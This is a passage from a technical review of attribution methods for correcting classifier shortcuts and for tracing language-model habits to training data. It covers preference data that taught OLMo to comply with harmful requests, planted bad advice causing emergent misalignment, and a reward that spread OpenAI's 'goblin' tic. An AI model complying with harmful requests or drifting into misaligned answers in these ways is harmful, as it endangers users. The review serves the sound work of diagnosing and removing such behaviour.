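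$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

The product $v^{\top}(a-z)$ is the distance between the activation and the clean average along the shortcut direction. Subtracting it gives every image the same value in that direction and leaves all other directions unchanged. The weights don't change. A second version adds the shortcut to images of every class, so that it no longer predicts the class, and then retrains the later layers.

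They tested both versions on handwritten digits, with 20% of the images of one digit tinted in a distinctive color. The original networks were about 99% accurate on similar test images, but when every test image had the tint, accuracy fell to as little as 10%. Retraining brought all the networks back close to 99%. Removing the learned direction without retraining also helped on tinted images, though less consistently, while removing a random direction made accuracy much worse than doing nothing. Removing one random direction out of hundreds would normally change very little, so the two removals may not have been equally large.

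Results on natural images were mixed. Anders and colleagues compared the retraining version with a good control, a network fine-tuned for just as long on unmodified images. When they pasted the shortcut onto every test image, the corrected network clearly beat the control for a watermark of Chinese characters on pictures of cartons and for a jigsaw pattern on pictures of puzzles. The two networks performed almost the same for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks.

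For skin lesions with colored bandages, the researchers report average probabilities instead of accuracy. Adding the bandage direction at one layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and the correction raised it to 0.96. This is a weak test, because the correction removed the same direction that they had added.

In the last case, a classifier that labeled faces as male or female with 94% accuracy used shirt collars as a sign of "male". Removing the collar direction made it less accurate overall. The removal corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones, but the classifier had started with far more right answers. The direction had also picked up other features, such as visible ears. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) similarly reports that the parts of a network's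 activations that carry a shortcut also carry some legitimate evidence.

### The same gain from random regions

None of the studies discussed so far checked whether a penalty on randomly chosen regions would have worked as well. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers questions about a picture.

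Visual question answering models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about the color of a banana have the answer "yellow", a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CP benchmark exposes this by giving the test questions a different mix of answers from the training questions. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 percentage points by training models to be most sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions.

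| Regions the training favored | Test accuracy with HINT (%) | Test accuracy with SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

HINT improved accuracy by 8.1 points with human guidance and by 8.0 points with random regions, so the choice of regions accounts for 0.1 points at most. The differences between the versions weren't statistically significant, and the versions got the same questions right or wrong about 90% of the time or more.

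Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training objective works by making the model fit its training data less closely, so it relies less on guessing from the question. HINT with human guidance lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%. It also lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the benchmark where the mix of answers is the same in training and testing. To test their explanation, they wrote a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers toward zero. When they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training data, test accuracy on VQA-CP reached 48.9%.

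Human guidance improved the attributions somewhat, but the image region that mattered most was a relevant one for only 30% of the correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Because these methods mostly failed to make models rely on the right region, the control doesn't show that relying on it would be useless. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, add that the image features given to such models often lack the relevant information. They found these methods much more effective when training and testing correct for that.

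The remedy also doesn't match the problem in VQA, where the shortcut is in the wording of the question and marking image regions cannot cover it. In the test with gray squares, the mask covered the shortcut itself. A general effect of weaker fitting is unlikely to explain the recovery from 55% to about 96% in that test, but it could easily explain the gain of 0.02 in AUROC on skin lesions.

### Retraining only the last layer

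The strongest attribution-free baseline for correcting shortcuts in image classifiers replaces only the trained network's last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fit the new layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut does not predict the label.

Correcting a classifier that relies on a shortcut can work because the network has often learned the right features as well. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst, rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the usual backgrounds with plain gray. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer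 gave too much weight to the background.

| Task and shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, before → after (%) | Average accuracy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bird; background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| Blond or not; gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| Whether two sentences conflict; words such as "no" | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not; groups mentioned | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

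Last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy in all four tasks, because the shortcut helps on typical images. Its results were still about as good as those of the best method then available, which needs every training image labeled for the shortcut and retrains the whole network. Last-layer retraining needs those labels only for a small validation set and takes minutes. It fails when the network never learned the right features, as happened in an artificial test where an easy shortcut predicted the label perfectly and the real task was hard.

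Assembling a balanced set still requires knowing what the shortcut is, and attribution can help people identify it. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, used heat maps to show people which part of an image activates a given network feature. People labeled 5,000 class-feature pairs in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and judged 630 to be shortcuts, such as rippling water for otters. Wang and colleagues then ranked each class's images by how strongly the shortcut appears and retrained the last layer on the images with the least of it. This narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the shortcut, with little loss of overall accuracy. Attribution helped people identify the shortcut and find suitable images, but the repair itself was ordinary retraining.

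### Recent comparisons, and the shortcuts that maps can't show

Most recent work on explanation penalties changes the form of the penalty or the source of the masks. *Learning To Focus* (2026) uses masks of the relevant anatomy in medical images and increases the penalty gradually during training. *CAMAL* (2026) rewards attribution inside the outline of an object and penalizes it outside. A developer who has such outlines doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, but must be sure they contain everything relevant. Better guidance doesn't always improve accuracy. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to guide the difference between a classifier's maps for its two possible answers. This did no better than ordinary map-guided training on familiar data, and on new data it did better in only one task, detecting synthetic faces, where AUROC rose from 0.602 to 0.651.

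*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence because it directly compares explanation-based corrections with popular methods that use no explanations. The tests cover artificial and real datasets, with little training data and very few examples that break the shortcut. The explanation-based methods generally did better, so these results favor attribution more than the skin-lesion and VQA results do.

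The most consistent method, however, was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which doesn't use a saliency map. It generates altered images that change the classifier's answer, has a person or another model check whether the true label has changed too, and retrains on the corrected examples. In effect, it tests what the classifier responds to, which a saliency map only estimates. Delzer also found that there were too few examples that break the shortcut for validation data to reliably identify the best model or settings. This affects every method here, including last-layer retraining, which needs such examples to build its balanced set.

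Input attribution has helped most when the shortcut is a visible, localized object that people can recognize, such as a source tag, a watermark or a gray square. They can then mark it, cut it out to confirm that it affects the prediction, and build a test set without it. Medical images contain many shortcuts of this kind. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives the example of treatment devices, which appear mostly in images of patients who already have the disease. A saliency map can highlight the device, but a clinician has to recognize that the device is a result of the diagnosis and not a sign of the disease.

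Other shortcuts have no specific location in the image. The maps in the previous section didn't reliably show dependence on a blurred background, and *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that attribution can miss a classifier's sensitivity to geometric changes. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies traces that cameras leave in photographs, which vision models can use to infer how a photograph was taken. A person can't outline these traces in an image, so the paper's correction targets them in the model's internal representation.

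## Removing or relabelling the training data blamed for a behavior

Developers correcting image classifiers mostly marked the shortcut in the picture, but with language models they more often look for the cause in the training data. If a few thousand examples caused an unwanted behavior, deleting or relabelling them and then retraining the model should remove it. Goodfire succeeded with this approach, while Rosser and Lee mostly failed, and the details of the two studies suggest why.

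### How to rank training examples

An influence function estimates how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the derivation. Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples, and then gives one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

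At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$$

Solving for the change in the weights, and multiplying by the effect of the weights on the behavior $\phi$, gives the influence of $z$:

$$I(z,\phi) = \frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

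- $\phi$ measures the behavior. For the shop's assistant it could be the log-probability of a particular late-refund offer. Its gradient shows which changes in the weights would make that offer more likely.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the example's own loss. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, so it describes the curvature. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat, because the weights can move a long way there at little cost.

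Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the behavior is $-I/n$.

The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight. Suppose the shop's assistant learns only the average lateness of the refunds in ten transcripts, by minimizing half the squared error. In this invented example, the average is 20 days, and one transcript has a refund 65 days late. Since $H = 1$, the influence of that transcript on the average is $65 - 20 = 45$. The formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by a tenth of that, or 4.5 days. The average actually falls by 5 days, to 15.

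The estimate is good here because the loss is a simple curve with one minimum. A language model's loss has many minima, and training rarely ends exactly at one. The Hessian of a 7-billion-weight model would also have about 49 billion billion entries. EK-FAC, an approximation used in several studies below, treats each layer separately and compresses the curvature within it. Methods that need less compute leave out $H$ and compare the two gradients directly.

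Probe-based methods compare activations instead. In the version that Goodfire used, the researchers start with prompts to which the model replied well before a training stage and badly after it. They run both replies through the earlier model, average the activations over each reply, and subtract the good reply's average from the bad one's. The mean of these differences is a behavior vector $b$. For each pair of replies in the preference data, they subtract the rejected reply's average from the chosen one's to get a vector $d$, and the score is the cosine similarity

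$$\cos(b,d) = \frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the chosen reply differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's bad replies differ from its good ones.

This seems to have little to do with influence functions, but Kowal and colleagues derived a close relative of it from them. In their method, Concept Influence, $\phi$ is the model's activation along a concept direction $v$, such as one for "evil" replies. They then replaced $H$ with the identity matrix, ignored how activations depend on the weights, and approximated the remaining gradient by a difference in activations. For a prompt $x$ with training reply $y$, where the model itself would reply $y'$, this leaves

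$$I_v(z) \approx v^{\top}\,[\,a(x,y) - a(x,y')\,]$$

Each step of the derivation discards information, so the faster score is plausible but may not agree with the full one. For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time spent estimating the Hessian. The formula above took 142 seconds, and a version without $a(x,y')$ took 57.

A language-model judge reads each example and scores how strongly the example shows the behavior or might encourage it. The judge uses no gradients or activations from the trained model, so its scores don't depend on what that model learned. It therefore serves as an attribution-free baseline for the other methods.

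### Tracing facts to their sources

Researchers can test a ranking without retraining if they already know which examples taught the model something. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) found facts that a language model didn't know, trained it on sentences stating them, and tested whether attribution methods could pick out those sentences from a set of candidates. Gradient-based and activation-based methods both did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model.

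The test somewhat favored keyword search. Its questions shared wording with the training sentences, and the model may have already partly learned some of the facts, in which case training on those sentences changed it too little for a gradient to detect much. When Akyürek and colleagues switched to invented facts about numbered entities and varied the wording, the attribution methods became much more competitive.

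Later work scaled up both approaches. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a gradient method that scores all 365 million passages of a pretraining dataset, for models with up to 8 billion parameters, without first narrowing them down by keyword search. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a text search that finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and trillions of tokens of training data in real time. A match doesn't show that the passage influenced the reply. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that some influential passages don't state the fact in question and only supply general associations with the people or the kind of relationship involved.

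In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why gradient methods often do worse than keyword search. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, and varied one property of the data at a time. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but 45% when there were 50. TRAK, another gradient method, fell from about 90% to less than 10%. When the data also contained irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones, regardless of how many there were per fact.

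One cause is the same saturation that hid the effect of anger on the furious customer's refund. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the usual training loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

After training, the model predicts the crucial word with probability $p$ close to 1, so the factor $1-p$ removes most of that word's contribution to the document's score. The score then mostly reflects words unrelated to the fact. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents, a simple gradient method found 100% of the right documents with these changes, up from 1%.

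They also removed top-ranked documents from the dataset of Akyürek and colleagues and retrained the model. If the ranking is good, the retrained model should forget the facts. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with the original version of TRAK and by 40% with the corrected gradient. The same correction increased the drop for EK-FAC from 30% to 46%. So a removal may fail because no small set of examples is responsible, or because the method ranked the examples badly.

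### A harmful habit removed from preference data

In the Goodfire study, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a behavior that nobody had deliberately introduced. After supervised fine-tuning, the open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests. After preference tuning, it still refused the plain requests but complied with many of them if the user added a harmless instruction about length or tone. The 32-billion-parameter version showed the same behavior more strongly.

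To build the behavior vector, they generated 8,000 prompts and kept the 150 on which the model misbehaved only after preference tuning and only with the added instruction. They checked the vector by using it to steer the earlier model. That model then complied much more often when the added instruction was present and hardly more often when it wasn't, which closely matches the habit.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen reply typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked pairs showed the reverse. How the dataset was built may explain the bad pairs. Several language models from a pool of 20 replied to each prompt, GPT-4o graded the replies, and the highest-graded reply became the chosen one. GPT-4o may sometimes have graded a well-written harmful answer above a refusal.

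The dataset has about 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri changed it in three ways, retrained the model each time, and tested it on 120 requests from a collection of real conversations, sampling 100 replies to each.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
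| Swap the chosen and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse school mathematics |
| Drop every pair with a reply from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in school mathematics |

The probe's ranking was compared with random removal and two other rankings, one from a gradient method called LESS and one from a judge that scored how toxic each reply was. Removing data by any of the three rankings reduced the behavior. The probe's ranking reduced it most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both of the others reduced it more at the smallest removal.

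Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. For each of the 8,000 prompts, the researchers generated and scored 100 replies with the added instruction and 100 without it from each of two versions of the model, or 3.2 million replies in all. At the judge's price of $500 for about 756,000 replies, scoring these would cost around $2,100. A developer who doesn't yet have good examples of the habit might therefore find the judge cheaper.

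The 63% reduction on held-out requests from removing 8% of the data is the best measure of what the attribution achieved. The removal did little collateral damage and did better than a language model that read the same data. Swapping the replies also trains the model to prefer refusals, so some of the additional reduction comes from new safety training. Dropping four of the 20 source models is a much blunter change, since about 37% of pairs would include a reply from at least one of the four if the models contributed equally. Four ranking methods also picked four different sets of models, and the 84% appears to come from the best set. A developer would have to compare that result with dropping four models at random before crediting the ranking.

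### Seven habits, of which one was removable

Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits more typical of assistants in general: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favoring China's government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To make many retraining runs practical, they reduced OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning to about 25,000 examples (1% of the full set) and trained a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, a probe, activation differences and a judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%.

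Refusal was the only behavior that clearly fell more than it did when random examples were removed. The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. About 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern". The 2,500 removed examples could have included all of them, yet the retrained model used the phrase as much as before.

Removing the examples that the probe linked to ethical frameworks reduced that habit, but the retrained model also scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other habit, so it had largely failed to become an assistant. Rosser and Lee also removed examples step by step in the judge's order for presenting both sides, and that habit never declined faster than under random removal.

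Better rankings might not have helped. Rosser and Lee deleted the bold markup from all the training examples, which requires no attribution, but the share of replies with bold text didn't fall. In a separate experiment, they trained the model only on coding problems, and every habit except refusal still appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mix.

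The evidence that specific examples caused refusal is much better. Removing those examples reduced refusal, and training on coding problems alone didn't produce it. The model began to refuse when Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples, as ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding data.

These results come from an assistant that gave usable replies 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model, so a full training run might give different results.

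### Tests with planted causes

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee used a 12,000-example dataset in which they had deliberately made half the examples risky financial advice. Training on narrow bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For each ranking, Rosser and Lee removed 6,000 examples and retrained. The last column below is $b_R - b_A$, the improvement over random removal.

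| Ranking used for removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) | Reduction beyond random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all data kept) | 0 | 18.72 | – |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94 | 0 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 | 1.79 |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14 | 7.80 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65 | 11.29 |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00 | 13.94 |

Removing training data at random reduced misalignment by 4.78 points. Removing the data that EK-FAC selected reduced it by 6.57 points, so attribution contributed only 27% of that reduction. With the probe, it contributed 70%. The judge did best, as one would expect when the bad examples are easy to recognize by reading them, so a developer facing this problem wouldn't need attribution.

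Filtering with EK-FAC removed 191 more risky examples than filtering with activation differences, but left about twice as much misalignment. The difference could come from variation between training runs, or some risky examples could do more harm than others.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found real differences of this kind. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and repeated each experiment with 12 seeds. The model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this, removing the 20% with the most influence lowered it to 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

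So when every example is visibly bad, influence scores can provide information that reading the data doesn't. But filtering is still a weak fix, because training on a random 5% of the bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. A developer could therefore delete most of the dataset without reducing misalignment. The rankings also transferred poorly between models. Scores from Qwen and Llama models worked less well for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores, and on career and education advice the scores of some models were negatively correlated.

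Kowal and colleagues ran similar tests on four datasets. Half of each dataset was good examples, and the other half was dangerous medical advice, extreme opinions, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. Removing examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the model's "evil" score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The activation methods, which need less compute, often did about as well when the bad examples resembled the test questions. For wrong arithmetic, which looks nothing like an evil reply, the method that needs the least compute sometimes failed completely.

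They also tried a public collection of human-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training a base model on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% ranked safest by the method that needed the least compute also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8, and avoided most of the training. The evil scores differ by only 1.5 points, and some of that difference probably came from using less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

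Some methods now find planted examples almost perfectly. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranked training examples by comparing activations together with their gradients. For harmful replies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 99.6% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted, compared with 5.6% for classic influence functions.

Finding many of the planted examples doesn't always lead to a fix. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies used to train a model to predict occupations. They measured how much more often the model recognized male physicians as physicians than female ones. Then they removed the 100 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of biased replies.

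| Training data | Gender gap, Llama 3 8B | Gender gap, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No planted examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With 150 planted examples | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100 examples removed by attribution | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 100 examples removed by text similarity | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Filtering the training data by attribution removed all of the planted bias from Gemma but only a sixth of it from Llama, even though attribution found similar numbers of planted examples for each (67 for Gemma and 61 for Llama). Differences of 0.02 could easily be noise, so attribution did not clearly improve Llama. The text-similarity filter, which doesn't use the trained model, made Llama much more biased. Pan and colleagues suggest that it removed useful examples along with the biased ones.

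### Why removal worked in one case and failed in another

The two OLMo studies differ in their data, training method and behaviors, so no single comparison can explain why their results differ. A natural explanation is that the harmful habit came from a limited set of examples, while the general habits came from almost everything in the data. The coding experiment supports this, because if coding problems alone produce a habit, removing a tenth of a mixed dataset can't prevent it.

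The planted tests suggest that removal works only if the remaining examples are too few to teach the behavior. In Rosser and Lee's test, the judge left 163 risky examples among 5,837 harmless ones, and the misalignment disappeared. Removal based on activation differences left 1,942 risky examples, and about a third of the misalignment remained. In the career-advice data, the source of the problem was well defined, but removing a fifth of the examples achieved little because so few were enough to cause it. The tests of fact tracing also support this explanation, because documents were harder to find when more of them repeated the same fact, and removal requires finding most of them.

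The format of the data probably matters too. The two replies in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect of topic and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. A demonstration has only one reply, so its score also reflects subject, length and style. A bad pair is also easier to correct than a bad demonstration, because a developer can swap the pair's labels instead of writing a better reply.

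However, removing demonstrations worked for refusal and for risky financial advice, so removal can work without preference pairs. The two studies are also hard to compare because of the behaviors they examined. Goodfire studied a failure to refuse, and refusal was the only habit that Rosser and Lee could filter out, so the studies' results agree on refusal. A better test of whether the data format matters would be to filter preference pairs for a habit such as presenting both sides.

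Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of the seven habits before fine-tuning, which only brought them out. The model may have learned how an assistant usually talks from the instruction-following examples in its midtraining. Almost any further assistant data, including code, could then bring out the whole set together.

They tested this by starting the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", a common opening in its training data. This moved most habits toward their level after fine-tuning, and for some it closed the gap. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, and refusal didn't increase at all. They also fine-tuned a version of the model from before midtraining and repeated the removal for two habits. The removal worked somewhat better on this version, especially for validating feelings, as expected if the explanation is right.

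This explains most of the failures but not all. The midtrained model seems to have learned to validate feelings at least partly from fine-tuning, yet removing the blamed data didn't work. A behavior learned in fine-tuning can still depend on too many examples for removal to work, or on examples that no method ranks correctly.

A developer can check for these problems before computing a ranking. One test is to nudge the model from before the training stage into an assistant role and see whether it already has the habit. Another is to train on a subset of data unrelated to the habit. If the habit appears in either test, deleting examples from that stage is unlikely to remove it.

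### Scoring tokens and features

Whole documents may be the wrong unit to remove. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace the toxicity of a 160-million-parameter model to its pretraining text. Dropping the highest-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

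The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and penalized about 2% of the tokens during pretraining instead of deleting documents. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, this reduced toxicity on held-out prompts by a factor of 4 to 10 without much loss of fluency. Yu and colleagues likewise found the evidence for a fact in a few tokens, and *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* reports that filtering out the contribution of neutral words improves the detection of unsafe examples. Matlin and colleagues caution that the toxicity experiment doesn't establish whether the method would beat a low-compute classifier that flags toxic tokens, once the compute used for attribution is counted.

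A whole behavior can also be too coarse a target for attribution. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, split refusal in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into 75 sparse autoencoder latents and fit a linear model that predicts refusal from them. They estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change the linear model's coefficients. Some examples mainly affected latents other than the intended ones, and retraining without those examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all 200. But the linear model predicted refusals of harmful prompts with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the examples may therefore have helped for reasons the linear model doesn't capture.

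## Tracing odd behavior in deployed assistants back to training

Rosser and Lee could test a suspected cause by retraining a small model many times. A company whose deployed assistant starts behaving oddly has a harder task, because any of several training stages could be responsible and repeating a stage for a large model is expensive. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described tracing an odd behavior to a plausible cause in training, but neither has published a test of whether correcting that cause removed the behavior.

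### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to count those words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

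The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the start of a conversation, and the instructions for the "Nerdy" personality asked for playful language. In a second count, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

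Instructions to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the words became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected the reinforcement learning that taught its models to follow personality instructions. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half. The effect was fairly consistent but may have been small, as OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the average difference in score.

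OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. To see whether it was spreading, researchers tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the instructions. This is possible because the model uses the same weights in both conditions.

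OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the model's answers containing creature words became examples for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

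The evidence consists only of usage counts and reward comparisons. OpenAI reports no analysis of the model's activations and no method for ranking training examples by influence. The parallel rise is also limited evidence, because any other training change that made the model more whimsical everywhere would have produced it too. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

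### A repair that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. Creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell when the personality was retired, but that drop is weak evidence that the training changes worked. The usage counts imply that mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if Nerdy users had switched to the other settings and the model had stayed the same.

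By GPT-5.5, the habit no longer depended on the personality. That model never had a Nerdy option, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company relied on an instruction in the prompt that Codex gives the model. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures that isn't clearly relevant to the user's request.

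Some outside evidence suggests the habit was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, as confirming the trend across GPT models in its own traffic, where no such instruction applied. But the post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to elicit a goblin in basic single-message chats, so the words were probably still rare in ordinary use.

It is unknown whether the training repair worked. TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) lists eight goblin phrases, including "spreadsheet goblin", from one long conversation about a presentation. Despite its headline, the article can't show that the repair failed, because it appeared in early May, when GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026, by which time OpenAI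 had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. There seems to be no public count of creature words in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6.

Filtering alone may not be enough, since deleting all the bold markup from Rosser and Lee's training data didn't make their model use less bold text. But OpenAI also removed the reward, which probably matters more.

### Turning an activation into text

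Anthropic investigated its case by reading the model's activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language although the prompt was entirely in English. Researchers looked for the reason with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that converts an activation into an English description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

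1. Researchers run a text through the model they want to study and record its activation $h$ at one token. For Claude models they usually do this about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation $h$ takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
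3. A third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It reads the description and computes an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make $\hat h$ closer to $h$. At the same time, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

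$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then kept the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

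A natural language autoencoder suggests what an activation represents. It doesn't estimate how much anything contributed to an output, so it isn't an attribution method in the strict sense, and researchers have to work out and test the cause of a behavior themselves.

### From Russian replies to untranslated training data

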